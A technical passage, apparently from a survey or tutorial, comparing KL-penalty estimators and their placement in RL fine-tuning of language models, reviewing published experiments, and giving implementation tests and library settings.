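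On-policy, the baseline only reduces noise. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large groups, the group average does this as well as the true value function would. But off-policy, omitting the baseline in the example would give every sample an advantage of 0.931, and the updates would pull the policy toward μ.

The result applies only to a penalty that is part of the reward, summed over the whole response, and recomputed with the current policy at every update. It does not apply to GRPO's k3 term, which is separate from the reward. It also does not apply to a penalty that the code computes once at sampling time, because that penalty uses log(μ/π_ref), which does not make the penalized reward constant.

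It is also weaker than an unbiased gradient. Away from the optimum, the update may point in a different direction from the true gradient, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum. Cao and colleagues bound the loss from learning on a finite sample, but the bound for the group-average baseline requires the data to cover every policy the model could represent. They show that shifting the baseline by a constant makes learning more conservative about poorly covered responses, and that the data then need to cover only the policy being compared against.

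### Anchoring the penalty at the sampling policy

The weights become unnecessary for another reason if the penalty measures distance from μ itself. Zhang's KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) starts from the problem of maximizing the average of a signal f, such as a reward or an advantage, minus β·KL(π‖μ). The solution is proportional to μ·exp(f/β). Taking logarithms gives one equation for each outcome,

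β · log(π/μ) = f − c,

where c is a constant for each prompt or prefix. KLPO fits this equation by least squares on the samples from μ. The gradient multiplies each score by the difference between the two sides. The gradient of the original objective is the same expression multiplied by π/μ, so the two agree when the policy equals μ.

The ratio appears only as a logarithm, so an unlikely token cannot produce an enormous weight. A software mismatch of 0.02 in a log-probability shifts the left side of the equation by only 0.02β. Responses from different checkpoints can go in the same batch if the code compares each response with the policy that produced it.

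Dropping the weight can lead to a different solution when the model cannot represent the ideal policy π* exactly. The original objective minimizes KL(π‖π*), while the regression minimizes the average of log²(π/π*) over samples from μ, so errors count more on outputs that μ samples more often. The squared log-ratio is twice the k2 estimator with π* as the reference policy.

The constant c is hard to compute because it requires averaging exp(f/β) over all outcomes. Zhang replaces it with the average signal plus β·KL(μ‖π). When the signal is a single-token advantage, its average is zero and the KL can be computed from the two next-token distributions. For whole responses, estimating the replacement requires several responses to each prompt, which takes a lot of compute for agents with long episodes.

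Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization, from Yao and colleagues, also anchors its penalty at μ but measures distance differently. Its penalty is proportional to μ·(w − 1)², which on average equals the squared change in each token's probability, apart from a factor for the size of the advantage. The method keeps the ratio in the reward term. The factor of μ stops rare tokens from dominating, so the common token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 adds far more to the penalty than the rare one whose ratio was 100.

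A penalty anchored at μ limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it goes. If each round reaches its exact solution and that solution becomes the next sampling policy, the policy after N rounds is proportional to π_ref·exp(N·R/β), which solves the original problem with a coefficient of β/N. After 100 rounds at β = 10, the policy is as far from its starting point as it would be under an ordinary penalty with β = 0.1, and it keeps moving. A team that wants the penalty to prevent exploitation of a reward model still needs a penalty term anchored at the original reference.

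KLPO can include a KL penalty toward the reference policy in its signal f. If f is the reward R minus b·log(μ/π_ref), with both log-probabilities recorded at sampling time, the policy stops changing between rounds when it is proportional to π_ref·exp(R/b). This is the optimal policy for the original RLHF objective with coefficient b, and β then controls only the size of each step.

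## Comparing the choices in training runs

The earlier calculations predict that k1 in the loss will not restrain the policy, that k3 in the reward will do damage, and that k3 in the loss will penalize the forward KL. Five papers tested some of these predictions by training language models.

| Paper | Model | Task | Penalties compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Mathematics | k1, k2 and k3 in loss, no penalty |
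| Shah and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, code, Countdown | k1 and k3, each in reward and in loss |
| Tang and Munos | Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, distillation | k1 and k3 in loss, correct gradients |
| Ou and colleagues | A diffusion language model | Sudoku | k1, k2 and k3 on whole responses |
| Zhang and Ba | Qwen2.5-3B | Questions with a search engine | Token-level penalties, one sequence-level method |

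In Countdown, the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The distillation runs have no reward, but in all the other runs a program can check the answers.

### k1 in the loss

Liu and colleagues trained their models with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics prompts for about 200 steps. Every update used fresh samples, with eight responses per prompt and β = 0.5. The next table gives average scores, in percent, on six mathematics tests and three general ones.

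| Penalty | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As predicted, k1 in loss behaved much like no penalty. Late in training, however, the 7B policy suddenly moved further from the reference than it did without a penalty, and gained almost no reward by it. Tang and Munos also found that k1 in loss earned the least reward for a given KL, whatever the value of β.

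Shah and colleagues saw worse effects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The Llama runs were unstable at every value except 0.1. For Qwen, they report instability at 0.1 and 1 in a figure caption but describe the run at 0.1 as stable in the text.

If the code averages both loss terms over tokens in the same way, adding k1 to the loss has the same effect as subtracting β from every response's advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, no advantage in these runs could exceed 1, so at β = 1 the updates never made a sampled response more likely, even a correct one. This explains some of the results. But the shift is small at β = 0.05, and oddly, Llama failed there but not at 0.1. Chance probably played a large part, and only repeated runs at each β could show where training starts to fail.

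### k2 and k3 in the loss

Liu and colleagues' runs with k2 and k3 are the most direct comparison of the two KL directions. Both penalties are loss terms with the same β, and if the code applies them to each token, as GRPO normally does, they differ only in their gradients.

k2 kept the policy closer to the reference, and its reward varied less. k3 let the policy drift further and scored slightly higher, by 1.8 points on mathematics at 7B and by 0.1 at 1.5B. Liu and colleagues prefer k2 because it is more stable and controls the policy more tightly.

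The table does not show which penalty is better, because both lost about half the benefit of training. The 7B model gained 22 points on mathematics without a penalty and 11 or 12 with one. At β = 0.5 the penalty was too strong for this task, so the weaker version had an advantage. A lower β with k2 might have matched k3 on both score and distance.

Scores on the general tests also need careful interpretation. Without a penalty, the 7B model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 18.2 to 81.7 percent after 200 steps of training on mathematics. The model probably learned to finish its answers in the expected format, since it could hardly have learned that much science from mathematics problems. The low scores with k2 and k3 may therefore mostly mean that the penalty slowed the model's learning of the format.

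### k3 in the reward

Shah and colleagues found that using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse for both models at every β they tested. It also hurt the performance of a Qwen3-4B model that they trained to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs.

This fits the earlier prediction that k3 in the reward penalizes the policy for producing tokens it should produce more often. The on-policy runs used verl, which caps k3 at 10 for each token. If that cap applied here, one tail token could still subtract 0.5 from a response's reward at β = 0.05, which is half the reward for a correct answer. At β = 1, it could subtract ten times the reward for a correct answer.

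### k1 in the reward against k3 in the loss

The two remaining combinations were both stable. They are also the usual choices in PPO and GRPO, respectively.

Shah and colleagues used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, five responses per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens. They tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. k1 in the reward did better on average everywhere:

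| Model | Relative gain on mathematics | Relative gain on science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative. If k3 in the loss scored 40 percent, for example, a gain of 19.06 percent would be 7.6 points.

Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients lead to better performance outside the training domain. The Qwen results suggest a large effect, but most of Llama's gain was on mathematics, possibly because the Qwen model was a base model while the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions. As with Liu and colleagues' tests, part of Qwen's gain in science may come from learning the answer format.

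A second difficulty is that the same β restrains the policy by different amounts under the two penalties. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 20 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. We treat the whole response as a single choice. The table gives the ideal policy's success rate under each direction of the KL.

| β | Reverse KL (k1 in reward) | Forward KL (k3 in loss) |
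|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92.2% |
| 0.3 | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 44.7% |

At β = 0.05, the policy answers correctly almost every time under the reverse KL, but 4 points less often under the forward KL. Shah and colleagues found that scores fell as β rose, and that the model trained on programs did best without any penalty. In such tasks, a penalty that restrains the policy less will look better. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because k1 in the reward also did best at β = 1, where the forward KL does slightly better in the calculation.

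Shah and colleagues measured forward KL and entropy in the Qwen checkpoints to look for a cause of the difference in scores. Forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, which penalizes it, and entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. They say neither finding directly explains the difference.

The lower entropy could affect the reported scores, which are averages over 32 answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 1. A less random policy makes fewer accidental mistakes at that temperature, so it can score higher even if its most likely answers are no better. The listed test settings also include a min-p value of 1.0, which would keep only the most likely token and rule out this explanation. But then all 32 answers would normally be the same, so the value may be a misprint.

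### Putting k3 in both places

Shah and colleagues also ran a more informative test on Qwen2.5-7B, with β = 0.1 and 150 steps. They tried the repair described earlier with k1 and with k3, putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss.

All three versions with the correct gradient did better than using k3 only in the loss. Using k1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and using k3 in both the reward and the loss did best on the science questions. Adding the missing part of k3's gradient was therefore enough to get the improvement without switching to k1.

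However, adding that missing part both turns the forward KL into the reverse KL and penalizes each token for divergence later in the response. We can't tell from the experiment which change helped.

The run with k1 in both the reward and the loss still did well, even though it contains the same noise term as k1 in loss. So at β = 0.1, the noise did little harm when another term pulled the policy back toward the reference.

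### Comparing at equal distance

Tang and Munos avoided the problem of unequal strength by plotting the reward against the sequence KL. They trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 7,500 MATH training prompts, with four samples per gradient. k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves at β = 0.001, and generally at other values of β too.

Shah and colleagues found a relative gain of 15.94 percent with nearly the same model and training set. The results are compatible if the two penalties held the policy at different distances from the reference policy in Shah and colleagues' runs. They are also compatible if the penalties affect performance on test questions differently, because Tang and Munos measured only the training reward.

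Tang and Munos suggest that the curves matched because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of the KL are nearly equal. They expect larger differences in long training runs but did not test this.

To study models that are far apart, they distilled a 70B Llama model into the 8B one on the same prompts. There was no reward, and the only aim was to reduce the sequence-level reverse KL. The results were:

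- k3 in the loss made little progress.
- The correct gradient for each token reduced the KL.
- The correct gradient for the whole response reduced it faster.
- Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline, or dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens, made the sequence-level version faster still.

This experiment tests the effects of KL direction and level separately. The first two methods are both token-level, and switching to the reverse KL in the second helped. The third keeps the reverse KL but changes the level, which also helped.

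The comparison favors the methods that did best, because they minimize the quantity it measures. Using k3 in the loss may have reduced the forward KL, which Tang and Munos did not plot. A student that starts far from its teacher will also produce many tokens with large probability ratios, so noise could have hurt k3's results as much as the direction of its gradient did.

In Strauss and colleagues' theory, sequence-level distillation takes exponentially longer for a student that starts by guessing at random. An 8B model that can already solve many of the problems is a much easier case, so the success of the sequence-level gradient does not necessarily contradict the theory.

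### A whole-response k3

k3 in the loss was stable for Liu and colleagues and for Shah and colleagues, but it failed in Ou and colleagues' Sudoku runs, described earlier. The main difference is that Ou and colleagues applied it to whole responses.

The importance weight in the reward term caused the same problem, so they divided its log-ratio by the response length before exponentiating. For the penalty, they switched to k2 instead. Dividing the log-ratio inside k3 would have kept the exponential small, but the result would no longer have estimated the KL.

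For diffusion models, the log-ratio is also noisy because Ou and colleagues estimate the bounds on the log-probabilities by masking random tokens. If the error in the log-ratio is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 nats, it multiplies the average of r by about 90. The same error has a far smaller effect on k2's gradient, which uses the log-ratio without an exponential.

The collapse with k1 fits the other experiments with k1 in the loss. The Sudoku runs say little about per-token k3.

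### Training on old samples

Shah and colleagues also tested the four placements in asynchronous training, where the samples lag behind the policy. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown at lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates. The runs used β = 0.005, 16 responses per prompt, up to 4,096 tokens per response and up to 350 steps.

Training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a lag of 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every test.

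These runs give the clearest evidence that a penalty can help when the reward is reliable. But with fresh samples, Liu and colleagues' models and Shah and colleagues' code model did better without a penalty. Zhang and Ba also report that full fine-tuning collapsed unless they kept a small penalty.

The asynchronous runs do not show that an unbiased gradient stabilizes training. With old samples, none of the four placements has an unbiased sequence-level gradient, and k3 in the loss worked even though its gradient pointed in the wrong direction. Both stable placements pull the policy back toward the reference, but the usual code applies importance weights to only one of them.

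A smaller lag gave a similar result. When Shah and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 into mini-batches of 256, k1 in the reward stayed stable, while k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward were more unstable than with fresh samples.

### Token-level against sequence-level

Zhang and Ba say token-level penalties are crucial for good performance. The next table adds to the earlier search results by giving separate averages for three sets of general questions and four sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

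| Method | General | Multi-hop | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.6 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| WARP | 14.2 | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| PPO | 47.6 | 17.4 | 30.3 |
| GRPO | 47.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |
| GRPO, moving reference | 51.2 | 22.5 | 34.8 |
| Top-k reverse KL | 52.5 | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Top-k reverse KL, extra entropy | 52.9 | 34.7 | 42.5 |
| Top-k forward KL | 52.8 | 34.5 | 42.3 |

WARP is an RLHF method with a sequence-level KL penalty. Like the last four methods in the table, it uses a moving average of the policy as the reference. Its result was 10.6 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for GRPO. This difference is the main experimental evidence for a token-level penalty.

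This is weak evidence, because WARP differs from GRPO in more than its penalty. As originally published, it also merges the weights of several separately trained policies, then moves the result partway back toward the initial model. A final score less than 5 points above the untrained model suggests that the method hardly learned the task. An unsuitable coefficient or the merging could cause that as easily as the level of the penalty.

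The PPO result also makes the sequence-level penalty a less likely cause. If the penalty was in the reward in this run, as it usually is in PPO, it lowered the score by at most about a point compared with GRPO.

### Forward against reverse KL

Zhang and Ba's comparison of the two KL directions with top-k estimates is better controlled, except that the forward KL run used a lower learning rate.

Almost all of the forward KL's advantage in the table is on multi-hop questions. On general questions, the two methods score within half a point of each other. The model trained with the forward KL apparently learned something that helps mainly on harder questions, perhaps to search several times before answering.

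Exploration is the most likely reason the forward KL did better. The forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training, and the reverse KL run's success rate leveled off earlier. Keeping the Δ effect described earlier, which the table lists as extra entropy, let the reverse KL catch up but made little difference to the forward KL. So the reverse KL can do just as well when something else maintains exploration.

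A lower learning rate can also slow the loss of entropy, and Zhang and Ba do not report a reverse KL run at the lower rate. GRPO with the moving reference gives another reason for doubt, since it scored below the top-k reverse KL even though its k3 penalty also has the forward KL's direction. Either the penalty's noise canceled the benefit of its direction, or the direction was not the main cause.

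### Weighing the two sides

Shah and colleagues recommend a sequence-level reverse KL and Zhang and Ba a token-level penalty, preferably a forward KL unless another term maintains entropy. They reached these conclusions under very different conditions:

| | Shah and colleagues | Zhang and Ba |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short mathematics answers | Several rounds of search |
| Reference | Fixed | Moving average |
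| β in the main runs | 0.05 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Winner | k1 in reward | Top-k forward KL, or top-k reverse KL with extra entropy |
| Loser | k3 in loss | WARP, k3 in loss, top-k reverse KL alone |

Both papers report something better than k3 in the loss, but they differ on what to change. Shah and colleagues changed its direction and level, while Zhang and Ba reduced its noise.

Shah and colleagues provide the stronger evidence for choosing between the two common defaults, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. They compared the two directly in two model families and at several values of β, and k1 in the reward did better, including with old samples. Their evidence on why it did better is much weaker, because switching to it changes the direction, the level and the effective strength at once.

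No clean test with a reward has compared applying the KL penalty at the sequence level with applying it at the token level. Tang and Munos's distillation runs favor the sequence level, but a distillation student is supposed to match its teacher everywhere. In training with a reward, the policy is supposed to depart from its reference where that helps, and a sequence-level penalty can discourage useful reasoning.

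### The missing comparison

None of the five papers trains the same model on a reward with all three of these penalties:

| Penalty | Direction | Level |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, counting later tokens | Reverse | Sequence |
| k2 in loss, for each token | Reverse | Token |
| k3 in loss, for each token | Forward | Token |

k2 in the loss is the link between the other two. It differs from k1 in the reward only in level, and from k3 in the loss only in direction. Shah and colleagues left it out because they limited their study to unbiased estimators, although its token-level gradient is correct. Liu and colleagues included k2 but had no run with k1 in the reward.

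A fair test would use a separate range of β for each penalty and compare the models at equal KL, measured in both directions. It would use one learning rate for all runs and report entropy alongside test scores. With four values of β and three random seeds, this would take 36 runs, plus three without a penalty, which is feasible for models of this size.

### Larger models and learned rewards

The policies in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps. The results that follow directly from the mathematics should hold at any size. For example, k1 in the loss will not constrain a larger policy either, and k3 in the reward will still penalize tail tokens.

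The ranking of the stable methods is less certain. Longer training moves the policy further from the reference, where forward and reverse KL differ more. Longer responses make sequence-level gradients noisier, and Shah and colleagues' mathematics responses had at most 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2's training used a token-level reverse KL at a much larger scale, but its report does not compare it with the alternatives.

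Long runs may also depend more on how the code handles the reference than on the estimator. Zhang and Ba gained 3.6 points with k3 just by letting the reference follow the policy. Liu and colleagues say that ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, combines k2 in the loss with a periodically reset reference. Shah and colleagues mention such resets as a way to recover performance lost to a penalty.

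The largest gap in these experiments is that none used a learned reward model, so none measured how well each penalty serves its original purpose of keeping the policy from exploiting one. A weak penalty often raises the test score when a program checks the answers, but with an imperfect reward model it could raise the measured reward while the responses get worse. The earlier example of a rare exploit suggests that the direction of the KL matters more with an imperfect reward model, but these experiments did not test this.

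## Testing an implementation and reading the warning signs

Most mistakes in a KL penalty don't stop a training run. The code still logs a plausible number, and the reward may rise. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* warns that the hardest bugs in this kind of code are silent, such as wrong masks, stale caches and mismatched array shapes. A reviewer can find many of them by reading the code and testing it on a few tokens before training starts.

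### Reading the code

Five facts determine what the penalty does:

| What to find | What to check |
|---|---|
| Estimator | The formula itself, because option names vary |
| Placement | Whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, adds it to the loss, or does both |
| Ratio | Whether r is π_ref/π or the inverse |
| Stop-gradients | Whether the estimate and any importance weight have a gradient |
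| Samples | Which model and decoding settings produced the tokens, and which model's probabilities the code uses for π |

Option names are a poor guide to which estimator the code uses. verl calls k1 "kl", k2 "mse" and k3 "low_var_kl". It also offers "abs", the absolute log-ratio, which does not estimate the KL. When the policy gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.4, "abs" averages 0.203, about ten times the KL.

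It is easy to invert the ratio when copying code between libraries. The k3 function in PyTorch's TorchRL library takes the reference's log-probability first, while verl's takes the policy's first. Swapping the arguments changes the sign of k1, which is easy to notice, but k3 stays positive. In the earlier tail example, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 under the policy and 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference, the swapped k3 averages 0.0092 instead of 0.0997.

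Before the first update, the policy and the reference are usually the same model, so every log-ratio should be zero apart from rounding. If not, the code may have loaded the wrong reference or applied a temperature to only one model. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also makes the log-ratios nonzero. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for one of the trainers in the TRL library, recommends disabling dropout for this reason, but the option to do so is off by default.

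The ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of its sampling copy should also start at 1. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* describes a diffusion training bug that made the average ratio 0.99996 before any update. The code had computed probabilities from unrounded samples but then stored rounded samples. Neither check can find a mistake that affects both models equally, such as scoring every token one position late.

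### Testing the gradient

On a small vocabulary, the average gradient can be computed without sampling:

1. Choose logits for the policy and fixed probabilities for the reference.
2. Write the exact KL as a sum over the tokens and differentiate it automatically.
3. Pass each token through the training code's own penalty and loss, as if the policy had sampled it, and record the gradient.
4. Average these gradients, using the policy's probabilities as fixed weights, and compare the result with step 2.

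When the KL penalty is part of the reward, step 3 must include the code that turns rewards into updates, with the task reward set to zero and any group normalization switched off.

The two distributions must differ substantially. The table shows the derivative for the first token's logit.

| Implementation | π = (0.5, 0.5), π_ref = (0.6, 0.4) | π = (0.9, 0.1), π_ref = (0.999, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
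| Exact reverse KL | −0.1014 | −0.424 |
| k3 in loss | −0.1000 | −0.099 |
| k3 in loss, ratio upside down | −0.1042 | −8.92 |

On the close pair, both wrong versions are within 3 percent of the right answer and would pass a test with a 5 percent tolerance. On the other pair, one is about four times too weak and the other is 21 times too strong. A test on identical distributions is even less useful, because the reverse and forward KL both have zero gradient there.

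The tail example, where the correct derivative is 0.0047, is also worth running because the second pair in the table doesn't trigger verl's cap on k3. The cap takes effect only when r is above about 13.6 or below about 0.000017, and that pair's ratios are 1.11 and 0.01.

Replacing the weights in step 4 with another policy's probabilities extends the test to samples from that policy. On the tail example with μ = (0.99, 0.01), comparing the result with the earlier table of weighted loss terms shows whether the code omits the importance weight, stops its gradient or differentiates it.

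The gradient test that MaxwellJryao added to verl for k3+ is narrower. It differentiates with respect to the log-probability, so it catches implementation errors inside the estimator but not a misplaced term or a missing weight elsewhere in the loss.

### Testing whole responses

A single-token test cannot show whether the penalty counts later tokens. The binary-sequence model that Shah and colleagues used to measure gradient bias works well for checking this. Each token is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is σ(a + b·c), where σ is the logistic function and c is the number of ones so far. The exact derivative of the KL with respect to a is the average over sequences of the total log-ratio times Σ(yₜ − pₜ), where yₜ is the token and pₜ is the probability of a 1. For b, each term in the sum is also multiplied by c.

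Two tokens are enough for a test. The policy has a = b = 0, and the reference has a = 0 and b = 2, so the models differ only after a first token of 1.

| Penalty | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level reverse KL | −0.142 | −0.250 |
| Token-level reverse KL | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| k3 in loss, for each token | −0.190 | −0.190 |

The parameter a affects both tokens, so the derivative with respect to a differs between the two levels. Longer versions are also easy to check, since there are only 1,024 binary sequences of ten tokens.

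Finally, doubling β should double the penalty's gradient. If it doesn't, the code either doesn't apply the coefficient or normalizes the penalty along with the reward.

### What to log

During training, five measurements cover most problems:

- the averages of k1 and k3 on the same tokens
- the largest r in the batch
- the share of total k3 that comes from the top 1 percent of tokens
- the gap between the sampling and training probabilities
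- the gradient norm with and without the penalty

The difference between the k3 and k1 averages is the average of r − 1, so it should be near zero. With n independent tokens, its standard error is √(χ²/n). For the close pair and 10,000 tokens, this is 0.002, a tenth of the KL, so a gap of that size can be sampling noise. A χ² computed from the batch can be far too low if the batch is missing tail samples.

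In a large batch, the top 1 percent of tokens supply about 1 percent of k3 in the close pair and 95 percent in the tail example. Real models put nearly all their probability on one token at most positions, so a few positions where the probability is more spread out can supply much of k3 even in a healthy run. A rise in the top tokens' share within one run is therefore more informative than any fixed threshold.

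Several training libraries measure the gap between sampling and training probabilities. verl, for example, computes KL, perplexity and χ². SWIFT bases its sequence-level χ² on the geometric mean of the token weights, which hides how much whole-response weights vary. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens with a per-token χ² of 0.01, the average squared weight of a response was 21,000, but the average square of the geometric mean is about 0.99. verl-omni logs the weights after clipping, so the logged maximum cannot show how large the original weights were.

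A penalty can work and still barely change the total gradient norm, so comparing that norm with and without the penalty can miss its effect. If the penalty's gradient is a tenth the length of the reward's and perpendicular to it, adding it raises the total norm by only 0.5 percent. Measuring the norm of the penalty's gradient alone is more useful. With k1 in the loss, that gradient is pure noise, so its norm halves when the batch is four times as large. If the penalty does pull the policy toward the reference, the norm stays about the same.

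Metric names can mislead too. verl's "actor/ppo_kl" compares the policy with the older copy that PPO uses, or with the sampling policy, but never with the reference policy. TRL logs "kl" only if β is nonzero. Because β is zero by default, a default run has no record of how far the policy has moved.

### A negative KL

Negative averages of k1 are normal early in training. At a KL of 0.0001 per token, the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.00014 and is negative about 24 percent of the time. The average over a million such tokens is almost never negative.

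If the average is several standard errors below zero, the samples probably came from another policy or the ratio is inverted. You can tell which by using the training software to generate a new batch from the current policy, at temperature 1 without top-p or top-k filtering, and scoring it with the same code. If the new average is positive, the original samples are probably the problem. If it is still clearly negative, the ratio is probably inverted.

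k3 cannot be negative in exact arithmetic, so a clearly negative value means a wrong formula or rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a log-ratio of 0.01 gives r = 1.0078, and r − 1 − log r comes out at −0.002 instead of 0.00005. Computing k3 in 32-bit precision removes most of this error.

### k1 and k3 disagree

The first step is to recompute the average of r from the raw log-ratios. If the average of k3 minus the average of k1 differs from the average of r − 1, the code is clamping one of the estimates or averaging them over different tokens. With verl's cap, for example, k3 averages 0.0153 on the tail example and k1 averages 0.0997, although r averages 1 and the two should therefore be equal.

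If the gap matches, the batch has too many tail samples (average r above 1) or too few (below 1). Either can happen by chance, but sampling from a different policy can also add tail samples, and filtered decoding can remove them. A new unfiltered batch from the current policy tests these explanations. If r still averages less than 1, samples drawn from the reference, as described earlier, show what the batch missed.

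### Sudden spikes

One token with r = 10,000 among 100,000 tokens raises the average of k3 by 0.1 and lowers the average of k1 by only 0.0001. A spike in k3 alone therefore suggests a few tail samples, and checking the largest r will confirm this.

If k1 jumps as well, the policy may have changed, or the machines generating text may have failed to load the latest parameters. Outdated parameters also widen the gap between sampling and training probabilities, so if that gap is normal, the policy has probably changed. Reading some responses will show whether they are repetitive or exploit the reward.

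A KL that becomes "not a number" has a different cause. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* traces one case to an option that excludes truncated responses, which leaves no tokens to average over when too many responses in a batch reach the length limit. Logging the number of included tokens shows when this happens.

### A KL that rises whatever β is

The test starts from a checkpoint that has moved far from the reference and runs for a few dozen training steps, with every task reward set to zero to isolate the penalty.

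| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The KL falls | The penalty works, but it is too weak against the reward |
| Nothing changes, and the penalty's gradient is exactly zero | A stop-gradient blocks the penalty, or the coefficient belongs to an inactive option |
| The KL drifts or rises | k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or a wrong sign |

The gradient test distinguishes between the explanations in the last row. If the KL falls, using k3 in the loss could still be the cause, because its gradient is too weak on outputs that the reference model almost never produces.

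How fast the KL falls is a poor test of whether β has its intended effect. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by its recent size, so with no reward, a penalty ten times as strong produces nearly the same steps. A better test is to compare the gradients before Adam rescales them.

### When a controller adjusts β

Some code changes β during training to hold the KL near a target. Lambert gives the rule from the first such controller for language models, published in 2019:

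e = (estimated KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e).

This makes runs with different random seeds easier to compare, because they end at about the same KL. But it also means that errors in the estimate change the penalty.

Suppose the target is 0.05 nats per token, β is 0.1, and the two models are those in the tail example. The true KL is 0.0997, so β should rise to 0.102. But nine in ten batches of 100 tokens contain no tail sample, and in those batches k3 averages 0.0053. The controller then clips the error from −0.89 to −0.2 and lowers β to 0.098, which weakens the penalty even though the true KL is twice the target.

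k3 is unbiased, but that does not help here. In a batch with one tail sample, k3 averages 0.95 and the error is 18, but the limit cuts it to 0.2. The rare high estimates can no longer balance the common low ones. If the policy stayed the same for 100 updates, β would typically fall to about a fifth of its starting value, while accurate measurements would have made it seven times larger. With k1, β would move in the right direction in more than 99 percent of batches.

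Unbiased noise slows the controller. If the KL is 10 percent above its target and the estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation equal to the target, the average correction is about a sixth of what it would be without noise.

verl has a similar controller, but replaces the 0.1 with the number of steps taken divided by a "horizon". Its example configuration sets the target to 0.1 and the horizon to 10,000. The target must be in the same units as the estimate. A KL of 0.02 per token is well below 0.1, but over a response of 200 tokens it adds up to 4 nats.

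According to Lambert, TRL has deleted its adaptive controller, and current practice favors a small fixed β or no penalty.

### Options and defaults in current libraries

Defaults change quickly, so the table dates each entry.

| Library | Date | Default | When the penalty is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO trainer | Mid-2026, stable version 1.6.0 | β = 0, and the reference is not loaded | k3 in loss |
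| verl | Page dated 10/01/2026 | Off in both placements | Separate switches for reward and loss |
| OpenRLHF | Undated, current in late 2026 | Not stated | An option moves the estimate into the loss |
| TorchRL | Undated, current in late 2026 | Not stated | k3 in its GRPO loss |
| Open Instruct | Lambert's 2026 lecture | Fixed β = 0.05 | In the loss |

TRL's option *use_bias_correction_kl*, off by default, multiplies k3 by an importance weight, as in DeepSeek-V3.2. It is unclear from the option's description whether the code differentiates this weight, which determines whether the penalty's gradient is that of the reverse or the forward KL, so users should run the gradient test. Hugging Face's documentation is also inconsistent about the default correction for the mismatch with the inference engine. The list of options labels token-level truncation as the default, but the actual default setting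 discards whole responses whose weights exceed 3.

verl's *Config Explanation* lists separate estimators and coefficients for the two placements. Changing *kl_loss_coef* therefore does nothing if the penalty is in the reward, which uses *kl_coef*. The page is also inconsistent about the default for *kl_coef*, giving 0.005 in the example file and 0.001 in the text. It lists an option called "full" for the exact next-token KL, but verl's code raises an error if anyone selects it. Both verl and TRL sample at temperature 1 without top-k or top-p filtering by default, as the estimators require.

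Shah and colleagues (2025) list settings for putting k1 in the reward:

- **verl:** *algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True* and *algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"*
- **OpenRLHF:** *kl_estimator="k1"*, with *use_kl_loss* not set
- **SkyRL:** *trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True* and *trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"*

The verl names still match verl's documentation, but OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* now groups the KL settings under *algo.kl*. The equivalent is *--algo.kl.estimator k1* without *--algo.kl.use_loss*. One of OpenRLHF's example commands instead puts k2 in the loss with a coefficient of 0.00001.

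These settings do not fix the advantage calculation. With "grpo", verl normalizes the penalty along with the reward, so β can cancel, as described earlier. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that training collapsed with the penalty inside this normalization. Anyone using the settings above should therefore choose "rloo", the leave-one-out baseline from Shah and colleagues' main runs, or set *norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo* to False.
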